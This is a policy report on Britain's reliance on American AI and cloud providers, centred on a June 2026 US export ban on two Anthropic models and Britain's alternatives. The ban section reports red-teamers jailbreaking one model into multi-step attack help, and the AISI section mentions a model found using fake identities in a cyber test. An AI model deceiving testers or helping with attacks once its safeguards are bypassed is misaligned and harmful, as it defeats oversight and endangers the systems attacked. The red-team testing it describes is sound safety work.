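1. How much AI improves a worker's performance on a task. Filippucci and colleagues assume 30%, the average of the three most precise results from experiments.
2. The share of tasks that AI can speed up. This is between 50% and 80% in finance, software and other knowledge-based services, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.
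3. The share of firms that use AI regularly in their main business. The economists project 30% to about 60% for Britain by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads as slowly as electricity, as quickly as mobile phones, or at the speed of computers and the internet.

For example, in an industry where AI can help with half the tasks, a 50-percentage-point rise in adoption would make work about 7.5% more efficient (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5). Britain does well in the projections because the five most exposed industries make up about 23% of its economy, compared with around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan.

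The lower figure of 0.4 points assumes slow adoption and the abilities of language models in 2023. The upper figure assumes rapid adoption and additional software built on those models. Current models can do far more, so the estimate may be too low. But it may also assume too much adoption, since the third number refers to regular use in core business functions and few British firms report extensive use today.

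Reeves converted the upper figure into "up to £140 billion" of extra output by 2035, whereas the government's interim response gives £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. The earlier date fits better because Britain produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth every year for a decade would add more than £400 billion.

Filippucci and colleagues say the gains depend on access to the world's most advanced AI models as well as on adoption, a condition Reeves did not mention. Britain can therefore either use American models or accept a smaller gain. This supports Shandro's case for adoption, but it also means Britain would lose more if access stopped.

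### Public contracts with American companies

Most British businesses do not develop their own AI. The ONS found that they mainly use free software or buy products from other companies, and that language models are the most common type of AI. Its figures do not separate American products from British ones.

The public sector's reliance is easier to document. Totals for each supplier are hard to establish because departments often buy through resellers, but several large contracts are public.

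| Supplier | Customer | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Public bodies across Britain | About £1.9 billion in 2024/25 | Software licences |
| Amazon | Home Office | £450 million over three years from 2023 | Cloud services |
| Google | Ministry of Defence | £400 million, signed in 2025 | A secure cloud |
| Palantir | NHS England | £330 million over up to seven years from 2023 | Software that connects hospitals' data |
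| Palantir | Ministry of Defence | £240 million over three years from 2025 | Data analysis for military decisions |

The most serious dependence is on the cloud. Dan Howl of BCS told Martin that Britain had "an acute dependency" on services such as Amazon's, which the NHS, the Ministry of Defence, the tax authority, the police and the courts all need. BCS does not think anyone assesses this risk carefully enough.

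Ministers have also signed voluntary agreements with the main AI laboratories: Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. The agreements set out areas for joint work and do not oblige the government to buy anything, but purchases and pilots have followed. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 staff to use ChatGPT, and the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for jobseekers on the gov.uk website.

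At the summit, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to share information about AI use in Britain with the new AI Economics Institute. British firms have made a similar promise in the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). The institute should therefore be able to study adoption in much more detail, but it will rely on American suppliers for some of its evidence. The best G7 comparison also comes from a company that sells AI and gains when governments worry about falling behind.

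### Why customers rarely leave

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year.

A hospital group or department that wants to leave has to do several things:

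1. Copy its data to the new provider, often paying the old one a fee for the transfer.
2. Replace databases, security tools and other services that work only on the old cloud, and rewrite the software that uses them.
3. Retrain its engineers and repeat its security checks.
4. Run both systems side by side until the new one is reliable, which means paying twice.

The transfer fee is rarely the largest cost of switching, though it gets the most attention. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped charging it in 2024 for customers closing their accounts, but those customers still had to rewrite their software. The CMA also objected to Microsoft's licensing terms, which make it more expensive to run Microsoft software on a rival's cloud. It recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules under Britain's digital competition law. The European Union has gone further with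 a law that will ban switching charges from January 2027.

Dario Maisto of Forrester told Computer Weekly that replacing foreign commercial products with open-source software was difficult, risky and often more expensive. Maisto also thought it unrealistic for a country of Britain's size to build its own cloud, because the American companies have had years to refine theirs.

Organisations can switch AI models more easily than cloud providers. A programmer can redirect a simple application from one company's model to another's in an afternoon, though testing the new answers takes longer. Switching becomes harder as organisations give AI more to do. An AI agent that handles benefit claims needs access to records, a set of permissions and months of adjustment to reduce its mistakes to a tolerable level, and much of that setup may work only with one supplier's system.

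Palantir's software raises a similar problem. The NHS still owns its data and can take it elsewhere, but hospitals build their waiting lists and discharge plans around the software that organises it. The longer they do so, the less useful the data alone would be to a new supplier.

### What the CLOUD Act permits

Foreign access to data is a separate worry. The Labour MP Emily Darlington told Martin that America had a "weird law" under which these companies essentially all report to the United States. She was probably referring to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which is narrower than she described. Darlington also said that Amazon and Palantir had repeatedly assured Britain of their independence.

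The Act applies to companies that store or transmit data for customers and are within reach of American courts. When investigators serve a valid order on such a company, it must hand over any requested data it controls, including data on British servers. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never reach the American authorities, although he said this had never happened.

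The law has several limits. Investigators who want the content of messages or files normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. A company can sometimes challenge an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and obeying would risk breaking British law. A 2019 agreement between the two countries, in force since 2022, bars American investigators who use it from deliberately targeting people in Britain. The agreement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because investigators can still use an ordinary American warrant instead.

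Encryption helps if the customer alone holds the keys, since the Act does not require a company to decrypt data it cannot read. This works well for stored files but is much less useful for AI, because a model on a supplier's servers usually has to process a question in readable form.

Most public bodies face little risk from a criminal investigation in the United States. Defence officials worry more about the separate powers of American intelligence agencies. The CLOUD Act does not let Washington switch a service off. Washington would need sanctions or export controls to do that, as it used in June against Anthropic's models. A department could therefore protect its data by encrypting everything and still lose access to the service.

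The terms of a contract can matter as much as the supplier's nationality. Google designed the Ministry of Defence's cloud to run on equipment disconnected from the public internet. That makes a sudden shutdown from California much harder, though the ministry would still need Google for updates and repairs.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab, the government's newest security institution, shows how protection and dependence can increase together. In October, HM Treasury presented Healey's AI package, which included the lab, partly as a way to keep Britain safe from threats. The lab will use AI to detect dangerous diseases earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

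According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will have up to £300 million:

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, special access and technical support |

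Up to two thirds of the total therefore consists of products that the donors sell. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, emphasised that none of the companies' contribution is cash. A credit costs the company less than its face value because the company sets the price and pays only to run the model. The lab cannot spend credits on equipment, staff or a British competitor's model.

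The offer is still valuable, because scientists at the lab will get some of the best AI available without paying for it out of the public grant. Special access may matter even more than the credits. AI companies restrict what the public versions of their strongest models will do in biology because the knowledge could help someone make a weapon, but a lab that works on vaccines needs some of it.

Special access also makes the lab harder to protect from a cut-off. A bank that loses one model can buy another the same day, but the lab would again need a company to vet its scientists and relax the model's safeguards. An open-weight model would avoid this step, but might be less capable.

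Officials have arranged several suppliers for the lab, which helps if one has a technical fault or raises its prices. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and may provide access to its Gemini models, while Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its specialised biology models. But American companies own all the general models, and Basecamp's probably could not replace one that reads research papers, writes code and plans experiments.

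The Cabinet Office did not announce how long the credits would last, what the lab would pay afterwards, or what it would use if access stopped. If the credits and the public money both lasted four years, the lab would be using up to £50 million of American AI a year on an annual public budget of £25 million. To maintain that level of use at the same prices after the credits ran out, it would have to find twice its government funding elsewhere. The government hopes for philanthropic money, but donors might prefer to pay for research rather than software.

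The lab would most need its models during a disease outbreak, when other governments would also most want the same computing power. It could prepare by keeping its data and software on British machines and running its most urgent tasks on an open-weight model a few times a year. Isambard-AI would be a suitable place to try this. Ministers have not yet appointed a director or chosen a site, so they could still make such tests a condition of the public funding.

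### Whether British users could switch

A good reply to these worries is that adoption increases Britain's bargaining power, because a country that uses AI well becomes a more valuable customer and a better judge of what it buys. Britain is a rich country with skilled engineers, and American companies compete hard for its business. A large customer can demand lower prices and better terms, and can leave if it does not get them.

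Humphrey, the government's set of AI tools for civil servants, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2025 officials paid for these models by usage through existing cloud contracts, so they could switch when a better one appeared. This gave the government bargaining power over the model companies, but the cloud providers were in a stronger position because they were paid whichever model officials chose.

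Bargaining power also works better on a company than on a government. OpenAI would not want to lose the Ministry of Justice as a customer, but it would have to obey an American export order however much the ministry paid. Britain's threat to leave is credible only if organisations have done three things in advance:

- kept their data, instructions and test results in a form that another system can use;
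- arranged access to several suppliers, including at least one that Washington cannot shut off;
- practised using the fallback, so that staff know what will stop working and for how long.

Current policy partly addresses the first two and covers the third least. The government's Technology Code of Practice tells departments to use open standards and plan how they buy technology, and separate guidance advises them to consider the cost of leaving a cloud provider. The government's model contract for large services requires suppliers to prepare plans for handing over the work and for recovering from a disruption. But a supplier's recovery plan normally assumes that the supplier is still willing and legally able to help.

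None of these rules requires a department to keep a non-American alternative for an essential AI service. The June adoption package also does not require businesses that receive support to have portable data, a second supplier or a tested fallback. The contracts with Arondite and Doubleword should make switching easier for the armed forces and civil servants, but ministers have not told departments to use the results.

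Banks face stricter rules. The Bank of England's supervisors expect them to have an exit plan for every important outsourcing contract that covers the supplier's sudden failure, and to test the plan where possible. Ministers could ask the same of hospitals, courts and benefits offices before they rely on an AI system for essential work. Each would have to name the tasks it could not stop, choose a replacement for the AI system and run that replacement for a day.

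Testing how a service would cope if its AI were withdrawn would cost money and slow some projects down. An office that has promised to adopt AI faster than its counterparts in Paris or Washington has little reason to spend a month on such a test. The government could change that by counting a service as successfully adopted only after it had passed.

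## The June 2026 American export ban and Britain's alternatives

In June 2026, with almost no notice, British users lost access to Anthropic's two strongest models for about eighteen days because the US government had barred foreigners from using them. There is little evidence of serious harm, mainly because the models were only three days old when access ended, but Downing Street could do nothing to shorten the ban. The available alternatives were other American models and Chinese models that anyone can download, as the British model did not exist yet.

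### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, including hacking, while Mythos offered more powerful cyber security abilities. American officials feared that users could reach those abilities by "jailbreaking" Fable, or getting round its safeguards.

*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, wrote on launch day that his colleagues had needed only a few hours to make Fable answer malicious questions. After two more days, they could sometimes make it carry out several steps of an attack. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests.

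Wheatley reported a belief that these results led to the ban, but also cited a different, more specific explanation from the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported that Amazon's researchers had used Fable to get information that could help with cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had telephoned the US Treasury secretary. David Sacks, one of President Trump's technology advisers, said the White House then asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic's chief executive declined. If AISI's work did contribute, British testers helped cause a ban that also applied to them.

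The order reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21pm in Washington (10:21pm in London). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asks Fable to read some code and fix the faults, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, and Davies's account of multi-step attacks sounds more serious than Anthropic's example. But its argument about consistency was reasonable, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak,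 and applying this standard to every developer would stop most new releases.

### The legal basis

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's statement referred to "national security authorities" without naming a law, but the law was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its rules, the department can write to a single company requiring it to obtain a licence for particular exports, as it did with chip-design software in 2025. The rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

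A British customer who asks Fable a question is less obviously receiving an export, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the Atlantic. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the files that contain a powerful model's parameters, with easier terms for Britain and 17 other partners. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Its own order controlled the use of a model as well as copies of it, and made no exception for allies.

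Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the export controls on Anthropic "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Fiona Phillips of the firm Marks & Clerk said that controls on chips usually set out the restrictions in advance, so businesses can write contracts around them, but Anthropic's customers had no chance to do this.

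### Britain's request for an exemption

Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. By Tuesday the government had little hope of success. In *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, Koopman (2026) quoted a *Telegraph* source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. American officials had also indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies.

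The "zero chance" remark came from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence of what the two governments told each other. It is clearer that the general restrictions ended before Britain had obtained an exemption of its own. Anthropic's executives also failed to reach an agreement at first, in emergency talks at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, joined remotely for part of the talks.

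The restrictions then eased in stages:

- By 26 June, Anthropic had permission to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to a 9to5Mac report that SC Media UK cites.
- On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing its security concerns, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned. SC Media UK says this followed the introduction of checks on users' nationality, and that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

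### What British users lost

Few British organisations could have built anything important on Fable in three days. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so a company that had already moved its software to Fable could move it back, though its engineers would have lost some time. The order did not apply to OpenAI's or Google's models.

Cyber security was the area most likely to suffer. Mythos was valuable because it could find software weaknesses, which defenders want to find before attackers do. At about the same time, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was launching Cyber Shield, an initiative to use frontier AI in national defence. The July reopening made no difference to organisations without approval to use Mythos.

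SC Media UK wrote of "widespread disruption", but its only specific example was North American. Legion, a start-up that makes AI for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. There is no reliable estimate of what the ban cost British businesses, but the circumstances suggest the cost was small.

*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) warns that companies building on American models would fall a step behind if such bans became frequent. The harm would also grow with use. A ban on a new model wastes a few days' work, whereas a ban on a model that has handled benefit claims for two years could stop the payments. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the compliance company IO, told SC Media UK that firms had rarely tested this kind of dependence because they'd had little reason to.

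### Whether Washington singled Britain out

The order treated British banks the same way as Chinese ones, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from American customers on the same evening as from foreign ones. A British company would therefore have lost access even if it had moved its headquarters to New York or hired only Americans.

Even so, the order distinguished between Americans and everyone else, and American institutions were the first to regain Mythos when the restrictions began to ease. Britain's complaint is therefore that its alliance with the United States brought it no special treatment. That is worse for a policy of relying on allies than a quarrel with Britain alone would have been, because ministers could try to settle a quarrel but have much less to offer officials in Washington who are thinking about foreigners in general.

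The nationality checks could make another ban easier to impose. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to the models in the US as well as abroad, so American businesses had as much reason as British ones to want them back. If Anthropic can now separate users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the US government would face much less pressure to end it.

### AISI's access to new models

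Kendall had offered AISI as her best example of a British strength that could make other countries need Britain. But AISI tested American models before release because their developers allowed it to, and Anthropic had other testers. In June, Anthropic listed AISI, the US government and several private organisations among the bodies that had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in September without offering it to AISI for testing. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had not happened before. The Turkish newspaper Dünya added that only selected American organisations could use the model at first (Oral, 2026, *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*). Later that month, Kelly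 (2026) described reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Two months earlier, AISI had found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber security test, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) says the company had not linked its decision to that finding. American policy is a more likely explanation, since it would explain why Mythos 5.1 was restricted to American organisations and why two rival companies left out AISI in the same month. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says British officials suspected the US government's involvement, and describes AISI's earlier access as patronage that depended on the companies' "good grace".

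The exclusion did not last, and AISI later tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The episode suggests that expertise gives Britain only modest leverage. AISI's skill gives developers a reason to invite it to test their models, and probably helped it regain access. But Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without AISI, and Britain had no obvious way to object. By Kendall's own standard, a keystone must be hard to do without. AISI's results also did not protect British users from the export ban in June, since evidence that a model is dangerous can also persuade Washington to restrict it.

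Parliament could make AISI's access more secure by requiring developers to submit their strongest models before selling them in Britain. Access would then depend on how much the companies wanted British customers. They might release models later in Britain, and an American export order could forbid them to send a model to AISI. Dacombe prefers to build on Britain's soft power, its ability to attract and persuade. That has produced results before, but they can disappear quickly, as September showed.

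### Other American models

The simplest replacement for a British user who lost Fable on 12 June was another American model. Switching to one of Anthropic's older models required the fewest changes. GPT-5.5 was also a credible substitute, at least for the code-checking task in the dispute.

The weakness of relying on a second American supplier became apparent within two weeks, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners, again because of the model's advanced capabilities. Any American model good enough to replace Fable fully might therefore be restricted too.

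| Alternative in June 2026 | Available at once? | Who could take it away? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude model, or GPT-5.5 | Yes | The supplier or the US government | Same government controls both suppliers |
| Chinese open-weight model on British machines | Yes, for those with the hardware | Nobody, once downloaded | Less capable, and harder to trust |
| Lumen Sovereign | No | Nobody, if the customer runs its own copy | Unfinished |

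### Chinese models on British machines

Once a British organisation has copied an open-weight model onto its own computers, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off remotely. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. The best of them are some months behind the strongest American models, a gap that is tolerable for most office work but more serious for cyber defence.

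Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the hardware required. Cosine's adapted version takes up about 595 gigabytes, and the suggested installation spreads it across eight processors. Eight of Isambard-AI's chips have roughly 770 gigabytes of fast memory in total, so they could hold one copy. A hundred copies would occupy 800 of the machine's 5,400 chips. That would be a reasonable use of a public supercomputer in an emergency, though it would displace researchers.

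A Chinese model running on a disconnected British server cannot send data to China. Political bias and hidden weaknesses are a harder problem, because training can leave them in a model and nobody has a reliable way to find them all. A hospital might accept that risk for summarising letters, but the Ministry of Defence probably would not accept it for planning operations. AISI could test the main open-weight models without any company's permission and publish which tasks they suit.

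Organisations can also retrain these models for their own purposes. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes how the information company pursued "AI sovereignty" by adapting two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The company used at most 368 advanced Nvidia processors at any stage and a team of no more than three dozen people. Thomson Reuters says this shows that many more organisations can reach frontier performance. That claim is probably too broad, because a model can be excellent at legal research without matching Fable at everything else. But a court or bank may need only a good specialist model.

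Britain would instead depend on Alibaba and Moonshot for future releases. If they stopped publishing their models, British copies would keep working but gradually become outdated. Friendlier countries offer alternatives. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, lists France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere among the "sovereign" developers, and suggests that what it calls the Mythos episode may increase governments' interest in training such models. Choosing one of these would make trust less of a problem, but the model might not be as good.

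### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine announced its plan for a British frontier model on 8 June, four days before the ban. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) names 13 organisations that will help design the model. They include the banks HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest, the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, BT, the London Stock Exchange Group and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* points out that the organisations have signed memoranda of understanding, not contracts. They will advise on what the model should do and how secure it must be, but have not committed to buying it.

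Cosine is very small for this task. The Next Web put its total funding at $8 million, while a press summary in Cosine's *Newsroom* gives $15 million and about 30 employees. But the company has a good record in coding models and experience with old programming languages that British banks and defence systems still use.

The model will be a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives a planned size of one trillion parameters, with 49.2 billion (about 5%) active at a time. Cosine expects its lead design to have 192 to 256 experts, with the router choosing six. Using only a few experts reduces the computation needed for each answer, but a customer's machines still need enough memory for all one trillion parameters.

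Cosine plans to "upcycle" an existing design instead of starting with an empty model. In general, upcycling works like this:

1. Engineers take a model that already works and add experts, often by copying the ones it has.
2. They continue training it on large amounts of text, so that the copies learn to do different things.
3. They train it on examples of good work, such as well-written code.
4. They give it long tasks that a computer can check, and reward the attempts that succeed.

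About a third of the computing time will go on difficult software engineering. The rest is for other specialised work, such as testing cyber defences, investigating possible money laundering and coordinating clinical trials.

### What 500,000 hours can buy

All the training is due to take place in Bristol on Isambard-AI's Nvidia GH200 chips. The Sovereign AI unit awarded Cosine 500,000 GPU hours. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* puts the supercomputer's total at 5,400 chips, so Cosine's allocation equals less than four days of its full capacity. The unit values a GPU hour at about £4.70, which makes the allocation worth roughly £2.4 million. ai@cam estimates that training an advanced model costs more than £1 billion, over 400 times as much.

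By a rough calculation, 500,000 GH200 hours would be enough to train a model with 49.2 billion active parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. The estimate assumes that a GH200 runs at 40% of its theoretical speed, or about 400 trillion calculations a second, which gives about 7 × 10²³ calculations in total. Training takes around six calculations per active parameter for each token.

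Cosine therefore can't train a competitive model of this size from scratch on its public allocation, but it could improve one that has already been extensively trained. The Next Web reported that Cosine would build Lumen Sovereign from scratch rather than fine-tune an open-source model. Cosine's own technical description fits poorly with that report, because it refers to continuing an earlier training run and to "instruction recovery", a step that makes sense only if the starting model could already follow instructions.

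Cosine did not name the starting model in its announcement. Its previous coding model, Lumen Outpost, is a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6, as Cosine's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* states. Kimi seems an unlikely base for Lumen Sovereign, because it has 384 experts and Cosine expects its own model to have no more than 256. But the base may well be another foreign open-weight model.

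If so, Lumen Sovereign could still give its users sovereignty, because a bank could run it on its own machines with no outside connection and nobody could withdraw it. But Cosine would need a foreign developer to publish a better base before it could produce a much better successor. Defence customers would also want to know whether the base was Chinese, for the same reasons they are wary of Kimi. Cosine's promise of "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure" is too strong either way, because both Isambard-AI and most customers' machines use American chips.

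Lumen Sovereign was still unfinished in early December. Cosine first aimed to deliver it in late 2026, and repeated that target on 1 July in *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026), which asked the public what the model should be able to do. By November, Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* was offering the trillion-parameter model and a smaller, 200-billion-parameter one from the first quarter of 2027. Members of the coalition should get early versions before the end of 2026. A delay of a few months is normal for such a project, and there are no independent test results for the model yet.

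### Reeves's instruments in a June ban

Even if every part of the March plan had been complete by 12 June, most of it would have made little difference to British users, because the order restricted models but not chips. Fractile's processors, a quantum computer and the Sovereign AI Fund's shares in medical and robotics companies would not have restored their access to Fable.

The public supercomputers would have helped if the government had already installed suitable models on them and arranged for essential services to connect. Reeves's plan pays for the machines but doesn't provide for either of these steps. Without them, the government would have had plenty of computing power but would have needed the first weeks of the ban to work out how to use it.

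British users needed a model on British machines and an easy way to switch to it. The Sovereign AI unit's small contracts with Doubleword and Arondite come closest to meeting that need. The scheme that pays for them opened in August, so the ban may have influenced it, although the government had already been planning to buy British AI.

Faster adoption would have made the ban more harmful. If Britain had already led the G7 in adoption, more of its businesses would probably have moved to Fable in the first three days.

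### The case for a British frontier model

Supporters of a domestic model see the ban as proof that Britain needs one. According to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026), George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, argued in October that Britain needed its own AI to avoid depending on foreign systems that could be cut off. His institute belongs to Cosine's coalition, so he has an interest in one such project. A guest writer for the University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, called the shutdown the "perfect example of the risk" and Lumen Sovereign part of the answer. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded more broadly that Britain cannot rely on its allies and must build more of the technology stack itself.

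The best argument from supporters of a British model is that a future ban could be broader. In June 2026, British users could fall back on older American models. An order covering every American model would remove that option, and China might by then have stopped publishing its best models. A country with its own model and the engineers to improve it could keep using and developing it. The engineers might be more useful than the model, since they could also adapt and check foreign ones.

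Others took the episode as a lesson in how to buy AI. Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, told SC Media UK that organisations should treat large models as outside dependencies, as they do cloud providers. Liu (2026) observed in *Sovereign AI is no longer a nice to have* that businesses were already adding open-source models to their AI supply chains, partly because of rising costs. On this reading, Britain needs several suppliers, with at least one model it can run itself, but does not need to build the world's best model.

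June's events fit this second view better. The ban was short and covered only the newest models, and older ones could do most of the same work. Building a British frontier model to protect users against such a ban would have cost over £1 billion. Britain would also have had to keep spending to stay at the frontier. Anthropic moved from Mythos 5 to 5.1 and then 5.2 in five months, so a British model that was at the frontier in June could easily have been well behind by Christmas.

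The evidence gives much less support to the idea that good relations protect a country. Britain had a technology agreement with the United States, a respected testing institute and a prime minister willing to lobby in person, but it waited as long as everyone else. Diplomacy may have helped AISI recover its access in the autumn, but there is no public account of how that happened.

Britain could also pay for a model that is below the frontier but good enough for essential services, starting from the best open weights available, which is roughly what Cosine appears to be doing. That would cost far less than £1 billion. The coalition's members could test early versions against an adapted Qwen or Mistral model on the same tasks, and ministers could wait for the results before spending more.

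Even some of the strongest advocates of British AI accept part of the case for several suppliers. Cosine coordinated the September letter in which executives asked the government for £20 billion. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the executives wanted ministers to support British models in fields such as defence and science, but also to ensure that critical infrastructure did not rely on any single model. That condition would apply to Lumen Sovereign too. They asked for a national plan within 90 days, by 27 December.
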